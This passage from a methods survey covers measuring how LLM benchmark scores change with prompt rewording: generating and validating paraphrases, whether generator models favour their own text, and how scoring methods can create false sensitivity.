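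Drawing on linguistics research, the tester first picks a way users' language varies and turns it into an explicit rule. The tester then puts the rule in a prompt with an example and some prohibitions. The prompt for prepositions, for instance, forbids synonyms. Under that prompt, the generator must also leave words in brackets alone and return the sentence unchanged if no suitable change exists. The generator then writes up to five paraphrases, best first.

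Chataigner and colleagues tried five rules with two generators, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, both at temperature zero. The test sentences came from the gender-identity part of BBQ, a benchmark for testing whether models rely on social stereotypes. Each BBQ question comes with a short description of a situation, and the generators paraphrased only this description. Human annotators then judged 4,452 paraphrases. When two annotators disagreed, a third decided.

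A paraphrase had to pass three tests: it followed the rule, kept the meaning and sounded natural. Because human annotation is slow, Chataigner and colleagues also built an automatic filter for each test:

- **Following the rule.** Software labels the parts of speech and checks, for example, that only prepositions changed. For formal style and dialect, trained classifiers compare the paraphrase with the original.
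- **Keeping the meaning.** A model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of the two embeddings must exceed 0.75.
- **Sounding natural.** An older language model, GPT-Neo, measures how surprising each sentence is. The paraphrase fails if its value, called perplexity, is more than 2.5 times that of the original.

The table compares the filters' decisions with the annotators'. Precision is the share of paraphrases accepted by the filter that the annotators also accepted, and recall is the share of paraphrases accepted by the annotators that the filter also accepted. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The last column gives Cohen's kappa for GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's paraphrases. Kappa measures how well two annotators agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

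| Rule | Example of a change | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal style | "I got your email" → "I have received your email" | 92.6 | 90.0 | 91.2 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Prepositions | "Results of the competition" → "Results for the competition" | 88.7 | 90.7 | 89.7 | 0.76 / 0.92 |
| African American English | "They are walking too fast" → "They walking too fast" | 82.7 | 76.5 | 79.5 | 0.45 / 0.59 |
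| Synonyms | "Google bought YouTube" → "Google acquired YouTube" | 66.6 | 90.6 | 76.8 | 0.23 / 0.16 |
| Voice change | "Pat loves Chris" → "Chris is loved by Pat" | 42.6 | 72.4 | 53.6 | 0.51 / 0.33 |

These F1 scores depend heavily on how good the paraphrases were before filtering. The annotators accepted about 33% of GPT-4o's voice changes and 39% of DeepSeek's. A filter that accepted every paraphrase would therefore have had a precision of 33 to 39%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 50 to 56, about the same as the real filters. For formal style, Chataigner and colleagues found that the three filters together did worse than accepting everything. The F1 of 91 mostly reflects the quality of the paraphrases before filtering. The scores may also be slightly too high, because the researchers appear to have set the cutoffs on the same human labels they used to test the filters.

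How much these error rates matter depends on a study's claim. With a precision of 43%, more than half of the accepted voice changes are faulty. Most of the faults were failures to follow the rule, such as an added synonym, and a variant like that can still ask the same question. A study of overall sensitivity could therefore include many of them and still be valid. But they would be weak evidence for a claim like "passive sentences lower accuracy", because most of them wouldn't change only the voice.

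Filtering can also hide real sensitivity. When no paraphrase of a sentence passes, AUGMENT keeps the original. If this happens for 30% of items, a true drop of 2 points shows up as 1.4, so a study should report how often it happened. Filters may reject the very wordings a tester wants, too. For African American English, the check for naturalness lowered performance more than any other filter, and Chataigner and colleagues suspect that GPT-Neo is biased against features of the dialect. (None of the annotators were experts in it either.)

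### Wordings from users

The most realistic variants would come from real users, but Chataigner and colleagues point out that privacy limits access to their prompts. Even with access, a tester would have to find many people asking the same question and then work out the correct answer. It is more practical to describe a problem to volunteers and have each one phrase the question. This gives natural wordings with a known answer, though it takes about as much work as writing variants by hand.

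| Source | Cost | What it covers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | Low for templates, very high for items | The habits of a few writers | Too little variety |
| Fixed rules | Almost none | Typos, spacing, layout, option order | Broken formulas, names or options |
| Free paraphrase by a model | Low | Whatever rewordings the generator favours | Changes of meaning that nobody notices |
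| Controlled paraphrase by a model | Low to write, higher to check | The types of rewording the tester chose | Variants that don't follow the rule |
| Users | High | How people really ask | Questions that differ slightly in content |

### What has to stay the same

A variant can keep the same correct answer and still change other parts of the test, so five things should stay constant across a set of variants.

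Every variant in a set should first ask for the same task, so a template that asks for the topic of a text can't share a set with one that asks for its tone. The inserted content, such as the passage, the names and any solved examples, should also stay the same. Romanou and colleagues include variants that add a persona or an emotional phrase to the prompt. These additions don't change the correct answer, but their effect shouldn't be reported as an effect of rewording, because they add material. Splitting words can do worse damage in tests that ask for code. Models copied broken names such as "numbe r" into their programs, which then failed to run although the logic was right.

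The level of reasoning should stay fixed across variants because "think step by step" instructs the model to work differently. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports that when models reasoned five times per question and a majority vote decided the answer, accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, while consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7%. The scoring mode should also stay fixed. A judge that rates replies from 1 to 5 produces a different kind of data from one that picks the better of two replies, even if their instructions otherwise match.

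The last requirement is that variants must ask for the same answer format. Messing excluded the fifth MMLU template because it didn't ask for a letter. His experiment covered 200 questions, three models and three temperatures, with eight replicates of each combination. Even with that much data, keeping that template and marking its cut-off replies wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance of the mean score from 2.7% to 70%.

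For the share to rise that far while the other sources stay the same, the variance from wording has to grow about 84-fold. One bad template can easily do that. The four accepted templates scored within 1.4 points of each other, so the standard deviation between them was at most 0.8 points. A fifth template that scored 60% would raise the standard deviation to 11 points.

Excluding the template was reasonable because the test's own length limit cut off the answer, whereas a real user who forgets to ask for a letter gets a longer reply and can read to the end. Raising the limit would also have worked. But a tester who drops templates after seeing their scores can make an unstable model look stable, so the rules for a valid variant should be written down before the first run. Messing at least reports the result with and without the template, so readers can judge the choice.

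### Prompts that leave out the instructions

Messing's fifth template was underspecified because it didn't tell the model what kind of answer to give. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that such prompts cause a significant part of the sensitivity reported in the literature. On this view, a model given only a text and the word "Sentiment:" has to infer the task, and small changes in wording alter what it infers. Pecher and colleagues count Sclar and colleagues' work among the studies that used such prompts. They also note that studies with fuller instructions, including those by Mizrahi and colleagues and by Errica and colleagues, still found large effects, though often from larger changes to the prompt.

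To test the idea, they compared ten minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts, which state the task and list the possible labels. The tasks were SST2 (deciding whether a film review is positive or negative), AG News (sorting news into four topics) and MMLU. They tested three of Meta's LLaMA models, each with and without training to follow instructions. They scored the answers both by comparing the probabilities of the labels and by searching the generated text for exactly one label. The table gives some of the results as mean accuracy ± standard deviation across each set of ten prompts.

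| Model and task | Scoring | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 base, MMLU | Label probabilities | 43.6 ± 14.4 | 57.0 ± 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1 base, SST2 | Label probabilities | 69.2 ± 7.3 | 85.4 ± 4.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2 base, SST2 | Label probabilities | 82.6 ± 5.1 | 77.6 ± 11.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1 base, SST2 | Generated text | 4.1 ± 3.6 | 72.7 ± 21.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1 instruction-tuned, SST2 | Generated text | 14.2 ± 15.4 | 91.3 ± 1.3 |

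As the theory predicts, nearly all of the variation on MMLU disappears once the prompt explains the task. But LLaMA-3.2 became less accurate and less stable on SST2 with instructions, and instruction prompts also did worse on AG News when Pecher and colleagues compared label probabilities. A standard deviation can be misleading without the mean. In the fourth row, the minimal prompts have a lower standard deviation only because almost all of them failed.

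Another weakness of the comparison is that GPT-4o wrote some of the prompts, mostly instruction prompts, from examples when the researchers couldn't find ten that were different enough. If the instruction prompts were more alike than the minimal ones, some of their extra stability comes from the narrower range of wordings.

Underspecification therefore explains some of the sensitivity, and sometimes most of it, but not all. A tester can find out how much by running minimal and full prompts as separate sets. A tester can also add solved examples, which show the model the task without describing it. With two examples per class, the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1's score on MMLU with minimal prompts rose from 51.2 ± 20.7 to 66.7 ± 2.4.

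### Checking the meaning

Embedding similarity is the easiest check to run, and AUGMENT uses it as its second filter. Romanou and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.962 between original and altered prompts, excluding their paraphrases. A high score doesn't show that two prompts ask the same question, because a tiny edit, such as turning "greater than" into "less than", can change the answer while leaving most of the sentence the same. A good paraphrase in completely different words may score lower. It is also hard to tell from an average whether a few variants went wrong. Embeddings are useful for catching large failures, such as a paraphrase that drops half the question.

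The right criterion is whether the correct answer still holds after the rewording. A model acting as judge can check this directly if the tester gives it both wordings, the answer options and the correct answer. Judges are fast enough to check every variant, but they make mistakes, so someone has to compare a sample of their decisions with human ones.

Human judgment is the usual standard for checking variants, but annotators don't always agree. In Chataigner and colleagues' study, kappa for synonyms was only about 0.2, mostly because the annotators disagreed over what sounded natural. They should agree more if asked only whether the answer has changed. One way to test this is to have someone answer the variant without seeing the original.

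The number of variants checked limits how low a fault rate the check can establish. If a checker finds no faults in 35 variants, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. With no faults in 100 variants, the upper bound falls to about 3%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes around 300 variants with no faults.

### When a model approves the variants

Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether prompts kept all crucial information after the four word-level changes they considered riskiest: typos, deleted common words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 100 examples of each change on each of six benchmarks, 2,400 in all, and they report that 99.8% passed. The five failures involved phrases such as "greater than", or small words that link quantities. Three experts also labelled 35 examples of each change on each benchmark, or 840 if none were missing.

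The 99.8% comes from the judge alone, and the human labels seem less favourable. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 94.0% of examples. Since GPT-5 flagged only five examples in total, nearly all the disagreements must be cases that people marked as damaged and GPT-5 passed. If the figures describe the same yes/no decision, people marked close to 6% of examples as damaged, about thirty times the judge's rate.

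A 6% failure rate would be large enough to affect the conclusions. GPT-5 was also one of the target models, and typos lowered its accuracy from 74.0% to 64.7%. If 6% of the questions had become unanswerable and GPT-5 guessed on those with 25% accuracy, they would account for about 3 points of the 9-point drop.

Romanou and colleagues checked their paraphrases in a separate step, but GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and rated them on a scale from 1 to 5. This is circular, because a model that treats "city" and "geographical location" as interchangeable when writing will probably do so again when judging. A high approval rate could mean either that the paraphrases are good or that the model missed its own errors.

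The human ratings make the check more convincing. Three annotators used the same scale, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5. GPT-4o's rating matched the rounded human average 83% of the time, but its ranking correlated only moderately with the human ranking (0.45), so it was a weak guide to which paraphrases were worse. The scale also measures paraphrase quality, so a fluent paraphrase could earn a 4 even if one changed word gives the question a different answer.

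A judge from a different developer would reduce the circularity, though two models trained on similar text may still share some errors. Testers can measure what a judge misses by planting faults. Romanou and colleagues mixed deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, into the human annotators' work to anchor the low end of the scale. Planting subtler faults, such as a changed unit or a lost "not", and counting how many the judge catches would show how far to trust its approval of the other variants. People can then check a random sample of variants plus those that changed a model's answer. The random sample is necessary because checking only the variants that changed an answer, and deleting the doubtful ones, makes the model look more stable than it is.

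## Whether model-written variants share the biases of their generator

Variants can pass every check that their meaning is unchanged and still give a wrong estimate of sensitivity, because a single model usually writes all of them. Different people phrase a question differently, but a model writes all its paraphrases in its own style, which may suit other language models better than real users' wording does. If so, the target model will seem less sensitive to wording in the study than it is in use.

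### Six possible distortions

Only some of these distortions make the target model look less sensitive to wording. The table gives the likely direction of each distortion's effect and the pattern it should leave in the data.

| What the generator does | Effect on measured sensitivity | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Writes variants that are too alike | Lowers it | Few changed words; one or two types of rewording dominate |
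| Writes text that models find familiar and easy | Lowers it when the study measures the drop from the original | Targets score higher on variants than on human wording and find the text less surprising |
| Clarifies the question | Lowers it among the variants, but widens their gap to the original | Added words; gains on ambiguous items |
| Favours its own family | Lowers the drop for related targets compared with others | Each target does unusually well on its relatives' variants |
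| Misreads an item as the target does | Lowers it for that target, raises it for others | Related targets repeat the same wrong answer; others change theirs |
| Refuses some items | Lowers it if the refused items are the unstable ones, raises it if they are the stable ones | Missing variants, concentrated in certain topics |

How much a text changes depends on the generator as well as the instructions. Chataigner and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rewrite the same sentences in African American English. DeepSeek changed about 22% of the text on average and GPT-4o about 5%, and GPT-4o returned 10% of the sentences unchanged. A target model that is sensitive to dialect would probably look steadier on GPT-4o's variants because they contain less dialect.

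When a generator clarifies a prompt, the change is easy to miss because it looks like good writing. Suppose an item is "What is the capital of Georgia?" and the answer key lists Tbilisi. If the generator writes "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?", the correct answer stays the same, so the variant passes the check. But a target that answers "Atlanta" to the original now gets it right. If all five variants specify the country, the target's answers to them will agree, and a study that compares the variants only with each other will count the item as stable.

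If the generator and the target model misinterpret a prompt in the same way, the target can look more stable than a model that interprets it correctly. For example, the answer to "How many months have 28 days?" is 12, since every month has at least 28. A generator that misinterprets this as a question about February might write the variant "How many months have exactly 28 days?" A target that makes the same mistake answers "one" both times and looks consistent. A target that interprets both questions correctly answers "12" and then "one", and the study counts this change as instability even though both answers are correct.

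When a generator refuses to reword some items, the study measures sensitivity only on the rest. Suppose a generator refuses to reword 100 items of a 1,000-item safety test, and rewording would change the target model's result on 40% of those items and 10% of the others. The true rate is 13%, but the tester would measure 10% after dropping the refused items, or 9% after keeping them in their original wording. Chataigner and colleagues warn that generators may refuse to rephrase hateful language, which is common in such tests.

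### Paraphrases against noise in Brittlebench

The suspicion that model-written paraphrases are too easy comes largely from a contrast in the October 2026 version of *Brittlebench*. Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (at its minimum reasoning setting), and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. The main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (maths word problems) and LogiQA (logic puzzles).

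They applied 15 changes in four groups. The first group added six kinds of word-level noise, including typos and extra spaces. The second put quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt. The third added a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. In the fourth, GPT-4o paraphrased the prompt by changing its words, changing its sentence structure or rewording it freely.

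The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the six benchmarks, under the most harmful change in each group. The prompts contained no solved examples. A negative number means accuracy rose under every change in the group.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Word-level noise | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
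| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −1.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | −1.78 |

(For the two Llama 3.1 models, the paper's own summary gives −0.01 and 0.00 for paraphrases, probably because it counts a gain as no drop. That hides the gains, which are just what we would look for if paraphrases made questions easier.)

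The worst paraphrase lowered Claude's score by 0.38 points, and the worst noise lowered it by 6.49. Comparing worst cases exaggerates the difference a little, because there were six kinds of noise and only three of paraphrase. But the average drops differ just as clearly, at 0.1 points for paraphrases and 3.2 for noise.

GPT-5 is the exception, losing 5.66 points from paraphrases. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI, so if a generator's text gave models from the same family a large advantage, GPT-5 should have lost less than the others. However, paraphrasing may not be the main cause of the loss. All 12 changes outside the padding group lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points. Even extra spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.68 points, compared with 0.19 for Claude. Something about GPT-5's settings or the extraction of its answers may have lowered its score on all of these prompts,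 which could hide a small family advantage. The loss also varied a lot between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's loss ran from 0.69 to 12.35 points.

Losses can be much larger when the model has to write out a solution. On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.1% to 20.5%. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level noise cut the same model's accuracy from 37.2% to 0.9%. But additions raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on GSM8K from 53.8% to 65.6%, so adding irrelevant text doesn't always lower accuracy.

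Paraphrases changed model rankings almost as much as typos did, although they lowered the open models' accuracy far less. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each task before and after each change, and a single change altered the order in 63% of cases. Without solved examples in the prompt, the mean Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.63 for line breaks, 0.67 for quotation marks, 0.82 for typos and 0.84 to 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase. With six models, one swap between neighbours lowers the correlation by 0.057, so the paraphrases were equivalent to two or three such swaps per task, and typos to about three. Some of these swaps may be random variation between runs, since the team ran each condition only once.

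### Two explanations for the small losses

Romanou and colleagues give two possible reasons why paraphrases did so little harm. Models may be robust to ordinary rewording, or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language or by writing the kind of text that models handle well.

Both explanations predict small losses, so the study can't distinguish between them. GPT-4o wrote every paraphrase and a program produced the noise, so the two groups differ in their source as well as in the kind of change. Suppose that rewording a question lowers a model's score by 3 points and GPT-4o's smoother phrasing raises it by 3. The measured loss would be zero, the same as for a model whose answers don't depend on wording.

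The gains for the Llama 3.1 models seem to favour the second explanation, since robustness alone wouldn't raise accuracy. But when the prompts included solved examples, the 70B model lost 3.3 to 4.3 points on the paraphrases, while the 8B model still gained 0.8 to 1.9. If GPT-4o had simply made the questions easier, we would expect the larger model to gain with or without the examples.

### What free paraphrases can hide

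If a generator's habits are the problem, one remedy is to specify the kinds of rewording, as AUGMENT does. Chataigner and colleagues used it to test nine open models, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, on all of BBQ and eight MMLU subjects. For each item, two generators each wrote five controlled paraphrases, one for each of five rules, and five free ones. They reported the percentage change in accuracy relative to the original wording.

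Chataigner and colleagues found that the controlled and free sets gave similar results when averaged over all paraphrases. No model's accuracy changed by more than 1.8% on BBQ or 3.8% on MMLU. Larger effects appeared for individual rules. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BBQ changed by only −0.12% overall, but rose by 1.9% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. For Gemma-3-12B, changing between active and passive voice lowered accuracy on BBQ's questions about disability by 7.3% and raised it on those about sexual orientation by 3.1%. Free paraphrases changed accuracy on the same questions by −3.5% and +0.2%. The researchers conclude that free paraphrasing obscures such effects.

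The evidence for this is much better on BBQ than on MMLU. On BBQ, 16 of the 45 combinations of model and rule differed from the original wording at the 5% significance level, and chance alone would produce about two. On MMLU, only 2 of 45 did. Six of the nine models also scored between 23.5% and 27.2% on the original MMLU questions, which is about what random guessing among four options gives, so their scores could hardly show an effect of rewording. The paper highlights a 6% gain from synonyms for one of the six, Falcon-7B-Instruct, but that gain is relative to the model's original accuracy and amounts to only about 1.5 percentage points. Gemma-3-12B's fall of nearly 12% on abstract algebra is also weak evidence, because MMLU has just 100 test questions on that subject. For a model that normally gets 40 right, the fall would amount to about five questions.

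Comparing individual rules to free paraphrasing as a whole is also unfair, because each rule's result averages two paraphrases per item, while the free result averages ten. Averages of two vary more, so the rules would look more extreme even if they had no special effect. A fairer test would split the ten free paraphrases into five random pairs and check whether the pairs differ from each other as much as the rules do.

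It is also unclear which set is closer to real use. Chataigner and colleagues say that free paraphrases are distributed differently from users' actual wording, but they illustrate this with a diagram and give no measurements of real prompts. The linguistics research behind their rules makes it plausible that people vary their language in these ways, but doesn't show how often they do.

### Whether models do better on their own text

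If GPT-4o handled its own rewordings unusually well, a study that used it as both generator and target would underestimate its sensitivity. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in *FLUKE*. They had GPT-4o make up to 17 kinds of small changes to test items, including typos, synonyms, passive voice, negation and a switch to Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. People checked the results, removed items that had become unsolvable and updated the answer key when a change altered the correct answer. That left about 100 items for each kind of change in each of six tasks. The instability score is essentially the percentage of items on which a model's result switched between right and wrong.

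Otmakhova and colleagues then compared human annotators' judgments of how well GPT-4o made each kind of change with how stable its answers were under that change. The correlation was low and not significant. For example, GPT-4o was good at writing Singlish, but its answers to items in Singlish were unstable. It often failed to replace a simple word with a compound when asked, but such replacements affected its answers less. The researchers conclude that testers can use a model's own variants to test it.

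This result makes a very strong link between writing skill and stability unlikely. But with 17 kinds of change, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. It also can't detect an advantage that applies equally to every kind of change. If GPT-4o were 3 points more stable on its own text throughout, all its stability scores would shift equally and the correlation wouldn't change.

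Comparing GPT-4o with other models on the same text is a little more informative. On four of the tasks, Claude 3.5 was steadier than GPT-4o on the changes that GPT-4o had written:

| Task | GPT-4o: instability (%) | Claude 3.5: instability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names of people, places and so on | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 12.7 | 9.7 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 2.9 | 2.7 |
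| Following detailed instructions | 10.8 | 8.3 |

Any advantage GPT-4o had on its own text was therefore too small to put it ahead of Claude. The advantage could still exist, because Claude may be steadier in general and might have led by more on its own text.

Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, report another null result, this time about model families. Their benchmark, CAB, contains about 400 open-ended questions designed to draw out bias about sex, race or religion. In one, a company founder, male in one version and female in the other, asks for an email proposing how to split the shares. GPT-5-mini wrote the questions and revised them over several rounds, keeping those that drew the most biased answers from one smaller model. Staab and colleagues repeated this with five smaller models, removed poor questions by hand and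 tested nine stronger models on the rest.

The stronger models did not give biased answers significantly more or less often when the tuning had used a model from their own family. Models with no relative among the five models used for tuning, such as Grok 4 and Kimi K2, showed patterns similar to the others'. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect of tuning. If tuning on a small Claude model had produced questions that mainly drew biased answers from Claude models, a difference should have appeared. A small effect could have gone unnoticed, particularly since only four of the nine models had a relative among the five.

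But we can learn very little about authorship from this result. Staab and colleagues write of "generator families", but GPT-5-mini wrote every question, and only the model used for tuning varied. Among the nine models, GPT-5 gave the least biased answers about sex. It may be less biased, or GPT-5-mini may write questions that suit a related model. GPT-5-mini also judged the answers, but lenient marking is an unlikely explanation, because Claude 4 Sonnet gave similar scores when it judged the answers about sex. CAB also measures bias in open-ended answers, so even a solid null result wouldn't settle whether paraphrases affect the accuracy of related models differently.

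### Testing whether the text is easier

None of these studies directly tests whether targets score higher on wording they find familiar. A tester could test this with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For each item, the tester would compute the target's perplexity on every variant and check whether the target answers the less surprising variants correctly more often. The comparison has to be between variants of the same item. Hard questions often contain rare words, so perplexity and accuracy could be related across items even if wording had no effect.

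If accuracy falls as perplexity rises, and the generator's variants have lower perplexity than people's, the model's familiarity with the wording could explain part of the difference in accuracy between the two sets. The tester should check this before applying a perplexity filter like AUGMENT's, because the filter rejects the paraphrases that would reveal the problem.

Direct comparisons of human and model paraphrases are also missing, though an older study provides a hint. Romanou and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2024), who tested models on instructions that people had reworded and found that scores consistently fell on MMLU and BIG-bench Lite. GPT-4o's paraphrases lowered the scores of the open models in the table above by at most 1.2 points, which fits the idea that its wording is easier. But Sun and colleagues reworded the instructions and GPT-4o reworded the questions, so the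 difference may have nothing to do with who wrote the text.

### A crossed test

To find out whether generators favour their own models, a tester needs at least two generators and two targets, with every target answering every generator's variants of the same items. Romanou and colleagues had only one column of such a table, because GPT-4o wrote all their paraphrases. Suppose that models A and B each write a set of variants and each answer both sets, with these accuracies in percent:

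| | Variants by A | Variants by B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 82 | 79 | 80.5 |
| Target B | 75 | 76 | 75.5 |
| Average | 78.5 | 77.5 | 78 |

Target A scores 5 points higher than target B on average, and A's variants are 1 point easier than B's. Neither number is a sign of favouritism, since A may simply be a better model and a clearer writer. The evidence for favouritism is that A does better on its own variants while B does better on B's. The interaction measures this as the difference between two differences:

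interaction = (82 − 79) − (75 − 76) = 3 − (−1) = 4 points.

If both models benefit equally from answering their own text, each has an advantage of half the interaction, or 2 points. Target A then gains 3 points on A's variants, 1 because they are easier for both models and 2 because A wrote them. Target B also gains 1 point because the variants are easier, but it lacks its own 2-point advantage on them, so it loses 1 point overall.

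The assumption that both models benefit equally from their own variants matters because other combinations produce the same four scores. A's variants could be 3 points easier for both models, with no extra advantage for A on its own variants and a 4-point advantage for B on its own. With two generators and two targets, we learn only that the two advantages add up to 4 points.

With an advantage of this size, target A's developer could more than double A's lead by choosing A as the generator, from 3 points on B's variants to 7 on A's own. Chataigner and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the generators out of the targets. That stops a model from answering variants it wrote, but models related to a generator could still have an advantage.

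Chance can also produce an interaction. Suppose switching generators changes each target's result on 15% of items, and the changes for the two targets are unrelated. With 1,000 items and one variant per generator, the standard error of the interaction is √(0.30/1,000), or about 1.7 points. The 95% interval for the 4-point interaction runs from 0.6 to 7.4 points. Halving its width would take 4,000 items.

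### Why people have to write some of the variants

The crossed test can't detect a bias that all generators share. Suppose that model-written text is c points easier than people's wording for every target. Then all four scores are c points too high, and correcting them makes no difference to the interaction:

((82 − c) − (79 − c)) − ((75 − c) − (76 − c)) = 4.

The result and the 1-point difference between the generators are the same whether c is 0 or 10. Adding more generators doesn't help if their text is easier in the same way.

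To estimate c, the tester needs variants that no model wrote. Suppose people reword the same items, and target A scores 77% on their variants and target B scores 72%. The targets averaged 80.5% and 75.5% on the model-written variants, so both score 3.5 points higher when a model writes the text. A study that used only model-written variants would have missed this difference.

The human-written variants also help divide the 4-point interaction between the two models. Compared with the human-written variants, A's variants raise target A's score by 5 points and target B's by 3. B's variants raise target A's score by 2 points and target B's by 4. If generally easier text helps both targets equally, each model has a 2-point advantage on its own text.

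The benchmark's original wording can't serve as the baseline for checking whether model-written variants are easier for the target models, even if people wrote it. The targets may have seen it in training, which would raise their scores on it. For example, if memory adds 3.5 points on the originals and easier text adds 3.5 points on the variants, the two effects will cancel and the target will look unaffected by the change in wording.

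People must write the new variants without help from a language model. Other people, who don't know which variants came from a model, should then check that each one has the same correct answer as the original. Otherwise, careless human rewording could lower the scores and look like a bias in the generators. The tester should keep spelling mistakes if the study is about real use, but correct them if it is about rewording alone.

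People only need to reword part of a benchmark. Writing 1,000 variants at one minute each takes about 17 hours. If switching from a model-written to a human-written variant changes the result on 15% of items, 1,000 variants would be enough to detect a 3.5-point difference for one target model about 80% of the time.

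## Scoring answers without creating false sensitivity

Even when the prompt variants are sound, scoring the replies can introduce errors. Rewording a prompt often changes the form of the reply, for instance from "B" to "I'd go with the second option". If the scoring method handles one form better than the other, the score changes even though the model's answer hasn't.

For variant v, let a_v be the target model's true accuracy, r_v the share of correct replies that the scorer rejects and w_v the share of wrong replies that it accepts. The measured accuracy is

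m_v = a_v(1 − r_v) + (1 − a_v)w_v.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% under each of two prompt variants, and the scorer never accepts a wrong reply. If it rejects 2% of correct replies under the first variant and 20% under the second, the measured scores are 78.4% and 64%, and scoring errors cause the entire 14.4-point gap.

Scoring errors that are equally common under every variant make real differences look smaller. If a scorer rejects a fraction r of correct replies and accepts a fraction w of wrong ones, it multiplies the real difference in accuracy between variants by 1 − r − w. For example, a scorer that accepts 20% of wrong replies and rejects no correct ones turns a 5-point difference into 4 points. Similar scores across variants therefore don't prove that the scoring is accurate.

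### Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters

To score a multiple-choice question this way, the tester gives the model the question and its options but, instead of letting it write a reply, looks up how likely the reply would be to begin with each of the letters "A", "B", "C" and "D". The tester counts the most probable letter as the model's answer. This is quick and always produces an answer.

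But the model may have been about to write "Sure" or "The answer is". The four letters might then share only a few per cent of the probability, and the most probable letter, which the method picks, may not be the option the model would have gone on to name.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable answer letter with the full written reply for six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. On MMLU, when the prompt asked for only a single letter, the two disagreed on 51.4% of questions for Llama-2-7B. Its accuracy was 34.9% by letter probabilities and 41.0% by written answers. For the first version of Mistral-7B, they disagreed on 15.1% of questions, and the two accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

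The disagreement also depends on the prompt, which is how it creates false sensitivity. In a separate test with 414 survey questions, one of Wang and colleagues' templates included an example of the format that ended in "Answer: C". Under this template, "C" was the most probable first letter for Llama-2-70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under a template that told the model to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. A tester who looked only at letter probabilities would have reported a dramatic change of opinion that readers of the replies would mostly not have seen. (The example did influence the written answers too. When its last line became "Answer: A/B/C", both measures shifted towards A and B.)

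### Searching the text for an answer

The other common method is to search the model's written reply with a list of text patterns. The first pattern might be "the answer is" followed by a letter, and later ones are usually looser. The scorer takes the letter or number from the first pattern that matches and compares it with the answer key. If nothing matches, the reply typically counts as wrong, as in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026).

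A loose pattern can also extract the wrong thing. The rules in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) end with a fallback that takes the first letter after the word "answer" or "correct". From a reply that begins "Option C is correct because", it would extract "b". GPT-4o mini also read every reply in that study, and its reading took precedence, which protected the results from such errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a similar problem with numbers. A widely available scoring script treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so a German reply of "1.000", meaning one thousand, would become 1. The same script returns nothing if the reply lacks a fixed introductory phrase.

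How often patterns fail depends on the model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, *ABCD* (2026) found that most models used the requested wording in more than 95% of replies, but two DeepSeek models did so in only about 70 to 80%. Without a fallback, at least a fifth of those two models' replies would have been marked wrong, whatever answer they gave. Patterns did even worse on Wang and colleagues' survey replies, where simple string matching identified the chosen option in 55% of test replies, while a small model trained on 1,000 labelled examples identified it in 99%.

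Testers often check their extraction patterns by hand on a random sample of replies. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* reports 98.5% correct extraction on 200 replies, which is reassuring for an average score but would be less so in a study of wording, where errors could be concentrated in one variant. With 12 equally common variants, an overall error rate of 1.5% could mean an 18% error rate under one variant and none under the others, and a sample of 200 would contain only about 17 replies to that variant.

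### Replacing the rules with a judge

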